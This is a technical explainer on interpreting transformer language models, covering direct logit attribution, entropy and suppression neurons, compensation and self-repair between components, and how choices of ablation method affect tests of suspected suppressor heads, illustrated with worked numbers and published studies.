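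Their strongest example is neuron 2378 in GPT-2 small's last layer (11.2378). When the researchers repeated 100-token passages, the neuron became much more active on the second copy, which is very easy to predict. Capping its activation at the average from the first copy reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

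Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which do change individual logits. They raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is, which moves the output closer to or further from the training text's overall word frequencies. One such neuron in Pythia-410M lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, because that model tends to overpredict common words. A layer can therefore limit confidence without using the mechanism Lv and colleagues propose for GPT-2, which is to promote words like "the".

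Confidence neurons may sometimes affect which answer the model ranks first. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. They conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt in a range of models, and that ablating these neurons significantly changes what the model generates. Under RMSNorm, rescaling alone cannot reorder the logits, so in models that use it an entropy neuron could change the top token only through its small direct effects on the logits. Those effects are enough when two answers are nearly tied, and they are the part of the neuron's influence that DLA can measure.

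### One MLP taken apart

*Darkness Visible* applies this kind of analysis to all 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 small's last MLP. It identifies seven "consensus" neurons that fire on most tokens, and uses the number firing as a sign of how predictable the text is at that point. For some of these counts, the table shows how much the MLP changes the probability of the token that comes next.

| Consensus neurons firing | Tokens | Change in the correct token's probability |
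|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 206 | +18.7 points |
| 2 of 7 | 3,051 | +4.5 |
| 4 of 7 | 12,617 | +1.4 |
| 5 of 7 | 34,155 | −0.4 |
| 7 of 7 | 77,950 | −2.0 |

High levels are far more common than low ones. Over all eight levels, the MLP lowers the correct token's probability by about 1 point on average.

The paper calls the MLP counterproductive at high consensus and suggests skipping it there. But the training loss gives more weight to changes in low probabilities than to similar changes in high ones. Raising the correct token's probability from 1% to 3% lowers the loss by 1.1, enough to offset about 19 falls from 90% to 85%. Even at full consensus, the MLP moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times. One would expect a layer that tempers confident predictions and corrects some weak ones to lose a little probability on easy tokens while moving more correct tokens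 into first place than out of it.

The companion paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), reports that when no consensus neuron fires, the MLP raises the correct token's probability by a factor of only 1.15, though it changes the overall distribution a great deal. This is hard to reconcile with the 18.7-point rise. If 1.15 is the ratio of the average probabilities, a rise that large would require a starting probability above 100%. Both papers, however, report that the MLP mostly redistributes probability over many tokens.

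*Darkness Visible* also reports an experiment that zeroed, for each of 20 factual prompts, the 20 neurons that a gradient-based method ranked as contributing most to the answer. The correct answer's probability rose by 8.0 points on average, and rose clearly on 17 of the 20 prompts, which means these neurons had been lowering it.

A different but overlapping set of 20 neurons, which the paper calls the exception handler, seems to help the model predict ordinary text. Zeroing that set raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.1%. On average, about seven of the 20 neurons in the factual experiment came from this set or from the seven consensus neurons. So some of the neurons that suppress correct answers probably help on ordinary text, though nobody has tested exactly the same 20 on both tasks.

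The paper's claims about what individual neurons do warrant more caution. It describes neurons 2123 and 2910 as pushing the output towards function words, and 584 and 2378 as suppressing wrong candidates. All four are among the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied, so a list of the tokens they favour describes the least important part of their output.

### Telling damping from an error

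A late MLP that lowers the correct answer could be doing any of several things, each with different effects on other prompts. For the letter-counting task, with "1" and "2" as the only serious candidates, the table shows how the correct count's lead would change under four simple rules.

| What the MLP does | "2" is correct and leads by 1 | "1" is correct and leads by 1 | "2" is correct and trails by 1 |
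|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every lead | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Takes 1.5 off the leading token | −1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Adds 1.5 to "1" | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Takes 1.5 off the correct count | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Halving every lead is general damping. It makes the model less confident but never turns a right answer into a wrong one, so it can't explain an error on its own. The second rule resembles copy suppression. It can overturn a correct lead, but it helps when the wrong token is ahead. The last two rules give identical results whenever "2" is correct, so we need prompts with the answer "1" to tell them apart.

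None of these rules applies only when the model is wrong. The usual comparison with prompts that the model gets right can therefore identify suppression specific to errors only if the two groups are closely matched. They need a similar lead for the correct answer before the MLP, because an MLP that halves every lead takes more off a large one. Where possible, they should also have the same correct answer and rival.

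*Semantic Gravity Wells* uses a similar design, with a task in which suppression is the goal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to answer a question in one word without using the obvious word. The study uses prompts on which the forbidden word had a probability of at least 80% before the instruction was added, and compares the 465 on which the model followed the instruction with the 438 on which it failed. The table shows the DLA scores for the forbidden word in layer 27, the last of the 28 layers, counting from 0.

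| | Model obeys | Model fails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | −1.2 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| MLP | +9.7 | +12.4 | +2.8 |

Only the heads lower the forbidden word's logit. The MLP raises it in both groups, but much less when the model obeys, and this accounts for most of the difference between the groups. A list of suppressors based only on sign would therefore omit the MLP. Without the instruction, the contributions in the two groups were nearly identical, so the difference comes from how the model handles the instruction rather than from how the layer behaves in general.

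These scores measure the raw logit of one word, so part of the 9.7 or 12.4 may be a rise shared by many tokens. The groups are also defined by whether the forbidden word ranked first, so some late component was bound to differ between them.

The study's patching results suggest that the MLP's weaker push is largely a response to the heads. The researchers took the stream at the answer position from a run without the instruction and copied it into the run with it. No layers follow layer 27, so copying the stream there gives the same output as the run without the instruction. On prompts where the model had obeyed, this raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. Copying after layer 26 raised it by 0.24, and copying after layer 24 or 25 raised it by at most 0.07. So even when the instruction's influence was removed from the stream after layer 25, the last two layers restored most of its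 effect. Only attention could have brought that influence back, because an MLP's input comes only from its own position. The researchers did not patch the MLP's output separately, so how much of the 2.8 depends on what the heads brought in during those two layers is unknown.

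## How does compensation between components distort the attribution?

A component's DLA score may not predict the effect of removing it, because the outputs of later components may change in response. In the worked example, removing head 3's −1.6 would raise the final logit difference from −0.7 to +0.9 if the last MLP's contribution stayed the same. But if that contribution fell from −1.1 to −2.0 after the removal, the difference would be 0.0 and the two answers would tie. The table shows this and three other possible responses, with the normalisation scale kept at 10.

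| What the last MLP does when head 3 is gone | MLP's contribution | Final logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| Makes up for part of the loss | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Makes up for all of it | −2.7 | −0.7 |
| Loses most of its own effect, which depended on head 3 | −0.2 | +1.8 |

Head 3's DLA score is −1.6 in every row, because the rows differ only in what happens after its removal.

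The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10, behave roughly as in the second row. McDougall and colleagues found that ablating L10H7 often makes L11H10 suppress more in its place. Both heads lower tokens that the residual stream already predicts, so ablating L10H7 leaves more of the prediction for L11H10 to act on. This helps explain why removing either head alone on the Mary and John sentences recovered so little of the correct name's lead.

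In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At each step, the MLPs raised the logits of all three answers, including any the model had already given. In the late layers, attention lowered the logits of answers already given, and the MLPs amplified that suppression. Disabling the responsible heads would therefore probably weaken the MLPs' suppression too, so the heads' direct logit attribution (DLA) scores understate their influence.

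### Erasure and self-repair

Two different patterns can make a component look unimportant when ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) separates them with a toy model in which a component A contributes to the output and a later component B reacts to A. The table gives numbers for this model.

| | A in the ordinary run | B in the ordinary run | Total | B after A is ablated | Total |
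|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | +1.6 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | +1.6 | 0 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.6 |

Ablating A changes nothing in either row, but DLA on the ordinary run scores B differently in the two cases. B looks like a strong suppressor under erasure, although it only cancels A. Under self-repair, B scores zero, so DLA on the ordinary run can't show that B would replace A if A were ablated.

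Self-repair can happen because a dormant component switches on or because an erasing component has less to erase, and real components can do some of both. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that reacts by adding −0.7x. Ablating the earlier component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The other 0.7x counts as self-repair, even though it comes from the later component having nothing left to erase.

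### A head whose output later heads remove

The clearest case of erasure comes from a very small model. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied GELU-4L, which has four layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. For each component, they measured how much of its output was still in the stream at later points:

projection ratio = (stream · output) ÷ (output · output)

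A ratio of 1 means that the stream still contains the whole output, and 0 means that nothing is left along that direction.

For head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2), the ratio stayed at about 1 from when the head wrote its output until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output, together removing a median of 91% of it. To test whether they were responding to that output, the researchers subtracted it from what those heads copy and left the rest of the residual stream unchanged. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so the heads had been reading L0H2's output and writing its negative.

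One possible purpose is to free up space in the 512 dimensions that many components share, by removing a vector that later layers no longer use. Elhage and colleagues suggested this kind of memory management in 2021.

DLA counts the writing and the erasing as two separate effects. At each position in 30 samples of training text, Janiak and colleagues took the model's two most likely next tokens and measured how much L0H2 and its erasers each contributed to the difference between the tokens' logits. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so on average the erasers cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 91%, because it covers only the direction that separates the two candidate tokens, while the 91% refers to the head's own output vector.

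They also built four prompts on which L0H2's score is misleading. In one, the model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and DLA credits L0H2 with favouring "bottom" over "top". When they gave L0H2 inputs from 300 unrelated texts instead, its score hardly changed, so it favours "bottom" whatever the prompt is about. The scores of four other heads with large contributions changed a great deal.

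Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. The patching test alone doesn't establish that, because a constant push towards "bottom" would still raise its logit. The argument is stronger when it combines the findings that the push doesn't depend on the question and that later heads remove most of it. The researchers chose the four answers because L0H2's output happens to favour them, so the prompts show that DLA can mislead, but not how often.

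Erasure could easily produce false suppressors in a study of errors. Suppose L0H2 adds 1.0 to the correct answer's lead and the layer-2 heads subtract 0.9. DLA then lists those heads as suppressors of the correct answer, although they would do the same on unrelated prompts. Switching them off might even fix the error, but only because L0H2's constant bias, which happens to favour the right token, would stay in the residual stream. Averaging over prompts with different correct answers, as Janiak and colleagues recommend, helps expose such cases because a fixed bias will help some answers and hurt others.

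### Adjacent layers that oppose each other

Partial erasure is common in larger models too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of different layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Updates from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or mildly reinforcing. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

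If two successive updates are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 between them means that the later one removes a fifth of the earlier one. But the removal is selective. Patrawala and colleagues examined how a layer reacts to small changes in its input and found that it almost fully reversed one group of the main directions in the previous layer's update and strengthened the other group by about half.

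They also tested whether each layer reacts to the one before it by scaling the previous layer's update up or down in the next layer's input. Doubling the update made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and the relationship was close to linear. When they removed the update, the next layer often wrote in the update's direction instead. The same dependence between two layers can therefore look like erasure in an ordinary run and like self-repair after an ablation.

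The opposition between layers probably matters less for attribution in the last few layers than the average cosine of −0.2 suggests, since it is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. Two layers' updates can also oppose each other overall while both favor the correct answer. Suppose each update has two entries, the first of which measures support for the correct answer over its rival. The updates (2, 3) and (2, −2) have a cosine of about −0.2, but both add 2 to the correct answer's lead.

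The finding is more relevant to claims about the middle of the network. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, for example "hundred" or "thousand" when a number is in the millions. They did not test this directly, but if it is right, an answer that ranks first in the logit lens at only one layer may be a candidate that was about to be removed, and the next layer's negative score would be a routine correction. An answer that ranks first for several layers is better evidence that there was something to suppress.

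### The Hydra study

McGrath and colleagues showed how much a layer's direct contribution can differ from the effect of removing it when other layers compensate. They used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each attention layer and each MLP, they measured the direct contribution to the logit of the model's top token, relative to the vocabulary average. They then replaced that layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the change in the same logit, averaging over 15 replacements to reduce noise.

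A layer's direct contribution and the effect of ablating it agreed poorly except in the late layers. Some disagreement is expected, because an early layer can matter a lot to later layers while contributing almost nothing directly. But for most prompts and layers, the direct contribution was larger than the effect of the ablation. Removing a layer should have had an effect at least as large as its direct contribution, plus any damage to later computation, unless something compensated for the loss.

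To find out what was compensating for the ablated layers, the researchers measured every later layer's direct contribution before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

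Many late MLPs had been lowering the top token's logit, and they compensated by lowering it less once the attention layer that promoted the token was removed. A strongly negative MLP score in this model therefore partly reflected strong support for the answer from attention. A search for suppressors would flag these MLPs even though the model answers these prompts correctly.

After ablations in earlier layers, later attention layers did most of the compensating, but by layer 23 the compensation came almost entirely from the MLPs. At that layer, the size of the removed contribution explained 92% of the variation in the compensatory response. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating an attention layer there that directly added 2.0 to the logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

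McGrath and colleagues also found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which could teach the rest to compensate.

### Individual heads are noisier

Removing a whole attention layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda repeated the test on individual heads and ordinary text. They define the amount of repair as

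self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's direct contribution

If a head contributes +0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = +0.3. For a suppressor, self-repair is negative. In the worked example, head 3 contributes −1.6, but ablating it raises the logit difference by only 0.7 because the MLP restores some of the suppression, so self-repair is 0.7 − 1.6 = −0.9.

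Many heads in Pythia-1B showed partial repair when averaged over a million tokens, and the pattern held in other model families. On individual tokens, the repair ranged from almost none to overcorrection by later components, where removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Head L20H14 in Pythia-410M showed no clear relationship between its direct contribution and the effect of removing it. A researcher therefore can't correct DLA scores for compensation by multiplying them all by a standard fraction.

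Some of the repair came from the final normalisation, which isn't a component at all. If the ablated head is the only thing that changes in the stream, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

where S and S′ are the normalisation scales before and after the ablation. Ablation usually shortens the stream, so S/S′ is a little above 1.

For example, suppose a token's logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Amplifying the original logit adds 0.30 and losing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They treat this as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and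 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

The 30% applies to the raw logit of the correct token. The share should be much smaller for a logit difference, as with the error from freezing the scale. Normalisation also had a small role in later measurements of logit differences, though these used different interventions.

A few neurons in the last MLP often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most for head L30H8 offset at least 10% of the head's direct contribution in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the head was ablated. The compensating neurons also varied between prompts, so a neuron that opposes a head on one prompt may well be unrelated to it on another. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on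 more than 16% of the tokens tested.

### Backup heads and copy suppression

The Mary and John task shows both kinds of compensation in the same model. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how every later head's direct contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total repair. With the name movers gone, the stream predicted "Mary" less strongly, so these heads suppressed it less.

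Much of the rest came from backup heads, which contribute little in an ordinary run but attend more to "Mary" and promote it once the name movers are ablated. DLA on the ordinary run identifies the negative heads as suppressors and the backup heads as almost irrelevant. It does not show that both would support the correct answer after the ablation.

Even in this well-studied case, it is only partly clear what triggers the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' output into the part along the direction that predicts "Mary" and the rest, then removed the first part from the later heads' input. This made little difference to most backup heads, so they must respond to the name movers' activity through some other information in the residual stream. Knowing which token a component promotes is therefore not enough to predict which later components will respond to its removal.

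### Is the compensation there before the ablation?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating components are already active in the ordinary run, and that ablation only changes their input. If so, words like "repair" and "backup" are misleading, because they suggest that a component waits for damage and then responds.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these core neurons gradually, from their normal value to their value on the opposite statement, and measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the correct verdict. The results fitted a straight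 line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the core's signal, which is +1 in the ordinary run, 0 at the midpoint between the two statements, and −1 when the researchers swap in the opposite value. The slope γ measures how the later component depends on the core, and "own" is the later component's contribution at the midpoint.

Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Sixteen of these had positive slopes and passed the core's signal on. The other 52 had negative slopes, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights because they oppose the core's signal more as it gets stronger. One Gemma neuron's contribution rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as they weakened the core's signal and then reversed it. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well, whereas the contribution of a component that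 switched on only after damage would have stayed flat and then jumped.

The formula may also explain components that look inactive. If "own" is +1 and γ is −1, the two terms cancel in the ordinary run and the component contributes nothing, but it contributes +1 when the core's signal is at the midpoint. Backup heads could work this way. Of the ten heads that the researchers could test in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, seven fit the line, all as counterweights.

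The proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that write words related to truth and falsity. Apart from the GPT-2 test, the study also covers only one kind of question. Still, it helps explain self-repair, which can happen without any mechanism for detecting that something is missing if the model's later components depend on the signal in a fixed way.

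The same approach explains some of the noise in ablation results. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. The midpoint is 4, so the part that distinguishes the statements is +1 or −1. Setting the neuron to zero moves the activation to 4 below the midpoint instead of removing that part. The result is a "false" signal four times as strong as the false statement produces. This reverses the neuron's signal on the true statement and exaggerates it on the false one. A counterweight will respond in opposite directions in the two cases, and neither response shows what would happen if the signal were absent.

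### Does compensation weaken in larger models?

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured compensation in six Pythia models, using sentences like the Mary and John examples. In each model, they disabled heads that directly support the correct name and together contribute about 0.8 to the logit difference. The table compares this contribution with the actual fall in the logit difference, averaged over 2,000 prompts.

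| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the logit difference | Share offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

In the three smallest models, disabling heads that supported the correct name slightly increased its lead, whereas their direct contributions would have predicted a decrease. In the two largest, the lead fell by about two-thirds of the predicted amount.

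Gupta and colleagues could account for the difference almost exactly:

fall in logit difference = contribution removed − reduced copy suppression − added support from other components − effect of normalisation

Reduced copy suppression supplied 0.58 of the repair in the 410M model but almost none in the 1B and 1.4B models, where other heads supplied nearly all of it. The total repair is similar across the three models, but the mechanisms are quite different, so a result about which components compensate in one model can't be assumed to hold in a slightly larger one.

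Many heads still compensated in the largest models. In the 12B model, the other heads' contributions rose by a total of only 0.07, but when Gupta and colleagues prevented 34 of those heads from responding, the fall in the logit difference grew from 0.58 to 0.88. The total may be small because increases and decreases cancel, though they haven't tested this.

Model size alone doesn't determine how much compensation to expect. The Chinchilla model in the Hydra study had 7 billion parameters and restored about 70% of the lost logit in some layers, while Pythia-6.9B restored 32%. The Hydra study removed entire layers, used factual questions and measured a centred logit instead of the difference between two names' logits, and any of these could have contributed to the gap. Some evidence outside Pythia also suggests that larger models compensate less. When Gupta and colleagues damaged heads by storing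 their weights at low precision, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 41% in the smallest OPT model they tested to 98% in the largest.

Gupta and colleagues' logit lens results also suggest that a late drop in the correct name's lead may not be an error. In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's average lead over the other name peaked partway through the network and then fell, even though these models preferred the correct name on at least 99% of prompts. In the 6.9B and 12B models, the average lead was highest at the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot and then correct this with suppression. Overshoot and copy suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it. The peak also disappeared when they compared the correct name with the vocabulary average instead of the other name.

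### When does a score predict the effect of removal?

Direct contributions and ablation effects sometimes agree. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared the two for individual attention heads on its reasoning prompts and found them strongly aligned. Compensation is therefore not a reason to distrust every DLA result, but the agreement has to be checked on the prompts and components being studied.

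*reward-lens* (2026) studied reward models, which give a whole response a single score instead of predicting a token. Across 64 attention and MLP sublayers, the size of a sublayer's direct contribution barely predicted the size of its patching effect, and the correlation was negative in three of six comparisons. Late MLPs had the largest direct contributions but almost no effect when patched.

Compensation may not be the main reason. Early layers act mostly through later ones, so their direct contributions should be a poor measure of their importance. Patching also typically copies a component's output from a contrasting example, so if a late MLP adds 5 to the score of both the better and the worse response, its direct contribution is large but patching it changes nothing. The comparison also used only one pair of responses for each quality it examined, such as helpfulness or correctness.

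A component's position partly indicates how well its score predicts the effect of removing it. Only the final normalisation follows the last MLP, so no head or MLP can compensate if that MLP is removed. In the worked example, removing the MLP's −1.1 would give a difference of about +0.4, apart from a change in scale. A head in the last layer has one MLP after it, or none in models with a parallel layout, while a head ten layers earlier has hundreds of later components that might respond.

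The original scores still describe the run accurately when components compensate for each other. Head 3 wrote a vector that contributed −1.6, and it added more to the wrong answer than the MLP did. Even if removing head 3 leaves the answers tied, that −1.6 was part of the original error, and the new result includes a different contribution from the MLP. But we can't conclude from the scores that, without head 3, the model would have answered correctly or a component with a score near zero would have stayed inactive.

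## How can a suspected suppressor be tested?

Direct logit attribution (DLA) can only identify suspects, because it leaves out a component's effects through later components and doesn't explain why the component wrote what it did. Testing can rule out many of these suspects. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models four labelled number pairs, such as "3,5,A", and a fifth pair to label by the same hidden rule. Wang used two families of rules, making six combinations of model and task. DLA suggested 20–30 heads in each combination, but only 11–15 clearly helped or hurt the correct label when Wang tested each head's direct path to the output.

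A head can also have a large score without mattering to the task. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* picked out heads that contributed strongly to the correct answer's logit, but mostly from parts of the text that did not contain the answer. Ablating them did no more damage than ablating random heads.

### Five tests

In the worked example, the logit difference starts at −0.7. The tests differ when the last MLP partly compensates for the loss of head 3 by contributing −2.0 instead of −1.1.

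| Test | New logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate head 3 and let the MLP respond | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| Ablate head 3 and freeze the MLP's output | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| Remove head 3's output from the MLP's input only | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| Ablate head 3 and the MLP together | +2.0 | +2.7 |

Ablating head 3 alone gives its total effect, but this test is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that was meant to ablate one head of GPT-2 small by zeroing a slice of the attention layer's output. The output matrix has already mixed the heads by that point, so the slice contains contributions from every head. The head should be ablated just before that matrix. On a word-copying task, the two methods gave almost unrelated results for the 144 heads (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads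 did not overlap.

Freezing everything after the head isolates its direct effect. If the replacement is zero and the scale is fixed, this effect is the DLA score with its sign reversed, so it adds no new evidence and is useful mainly for comparison with the total effect. *Successor Heads* (2023) explains that the indirect effect can be isolated by running the model with the replacement in place and swapping the head's original output back in at the end.

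Path patching measures a component's effect along one route at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives each later component its own copy of an earlier component's output, so that a researcher can change one copy without changing the others. In the example, removing head 3 from only the MLP's input lowers the logit difference by 0.9. Head 3 therefore hurts the correct answer directly but also makes the MLP hurt it less.

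Joint ablation can reveal suppression that single ablations miss. Ablating head 3 alone raises the logit difference by 0.7, and ablating the MLP alone raises it by 1.1, but ablating both raises it by 2.7, more than the sum of the separate effects. The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small are a real example of this.

Ablating several heads together can also have a smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the joint effect was only 17–24% of the sum for a group of six heads, but 96–148% for a group of ten. A chain of heads would explain the low figure better than the paper's explanation, which is that the six heads compensate for each other. If one head feeds another, removing either breaks the same chain, so the sum counts the damage twice. Compensation should instead push the joint effect above the sum, because it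 makes single ablations look too weak.

Suspects should be tested together only if they have the same sign, because opposite effects can cancel out. On one task in Pythia-410M, Wang found that removing the heads that hurt the correct label raised its log-odds by 0.29, removing the helpful heads lowered them by 0.25, and removing both groups changed almost nothing. Zeroing only the harmful heads raised accuracy on 500 new prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings, showing that these heads were suppressing correct answers.

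These tests don't show why a head writes what it does. To find out, a researcher has to change what the head reads or where it attends while keeping the rest of its computation fixed. Wang took the head with the most negative average DLA score in each setting, kept its attention weights, and shuffled the value vectors among the positions. This removed 52–83% of the negative score, so most of the suppression depended on what the head had read at particular positions. The shuffle would not have changed the score of a head that pushed against the correct label regardless of the prompt's content.

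### What should replace the output?

An ablation replaces a component's output with another value. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and the deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

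Zero ablation removes a head's average output, which can make a harmless head look like a suppressor. Suppose a head writes about 5 units along some direction on every prompt, and this direction has no direct effect on the answer. A later neuron has an activation of max(0, 3 − s), where s is the amount along that direction, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the correct answer's lead. In ordinary runs s is about 5, so the neuron is inactive. Zeroing the head sets s to 0, which raises the neuron's activation to 3 and the correct answer's lead by 1.2. This gain comes entirely from a neuron that never fires in normal use. Mean ablation would leave s at about 5, so the lead would not change.

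*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this kind of misleading input "spoofing". It proposes replacing the component's output with whichever constant gives the model the lowest loss, which minimizes spoofing. This is risky when testing a suspected suppressor, because a constant fitted on the model's errors may itself promote the correct answers and make the original output look harmful by comparison.

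Mean ablation has the opposite weakness. Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). If the last MLP in a letter-counting model pushes towards "1" on every prompt, its average output contains the same push, so mean ablation would leave the bias in place and the MLP would wrongly appear not to suppress the correct answer.

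Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a case in which two heads' apparent importance depended on the replacement input. They tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which it normally continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Giving a noisy version of the input to one head lowered this to 82.5%, and giving it to the other lowered it to 83.9%. Giving the heads the input from a prompt with a different number left it at about 88%. The researchers suggest that these heads help the model recognise that the earlier token is a number. Every prompt in the set has a number there, so swapping one for another doesn't remove that information.

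Mean and resample ablation can also disagree, because the average of many outputs may be a vector that the head never produces. McGrath and colleagues consider resampling the most principled choice, since every replacement is an activation that occurs naturally. But the replacement also carries information from the other prompt. If a head's output from a sentence about Alice replaces its output from one about John, "John" may become less likely only because "Alice" has become more likely.

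The choice of ablation method sometimes matters little. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on a set of maths problems by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. In other studies, the choice changes the conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a small effect that was statistically significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation. Wang's results lie in between. Replacing the harmful heads' outputs with their averages still raised the correct label's log-odds in all six settings, but the change in accuracy now ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. The evidence for a suppressor is stronger if the correct answer gains under both mean and resample ablation. If it gains only under zero ablation, the head may have a constant bias or the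 gain may come from spoofing, and further tests are needed to tell which.

### A suppressing head tested in full

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports an unusually complete series of tests on one head. In the Mary and John task, where "Mary" is correct, the head lowers the logit of "John". It therefore helps the right answer by suppressing the wrong one, but the same tests would work for a head that suppresses the right answer, with the expected signs reversed.

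For a period early in training, Pythia-160M usually ranks the wrong name above the correct one. At step 2,000 of 143,000, it ranks "Mary" above "John" on only 31.7% of prompts, and the average logit difference is −0.753. By the end of training, the difference is +3.790.

To find the head, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each of the finished model's 144 heads, one at a time, with that head's average output. Replacing L8H9 had the largest effect, cutting the logit difference from 3.790 to 1.131. The model still gave "Mary" the higher logit on 77.7% of prompts, so other components must contribute too. Since the researchers chose L8H9 because it had the largest effect, the size of that effect is not independent evidence.

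They then followed the same head back through training.

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Projection of the output onto "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.22 |

The head became active just as the model began to recover, but many other things change over 1,000 training steps. To test whether the head could cause the recovery, the researchers used two methods to copy it from the finished model into the model at step 2,000.

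The first was an activation graft, which inserts the head's output from the finished model into the early model. This raised the logit difference by 0.583. Grafting a different head with an output of similar size raised it by only 0.013.

The second was a parameter transplant, which copies the head's weights into the early model and lets that model compute the head's output itself. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value, and the model gave "Mary" the higher logit on 68.7% of prompts. Transplanting the corresponding head closed 68% of the gap in the 410M-parameter model and 41% in the 1B-parameter model. Transplanting eight random heads into the 160M-parameter model slightly widened the gap.

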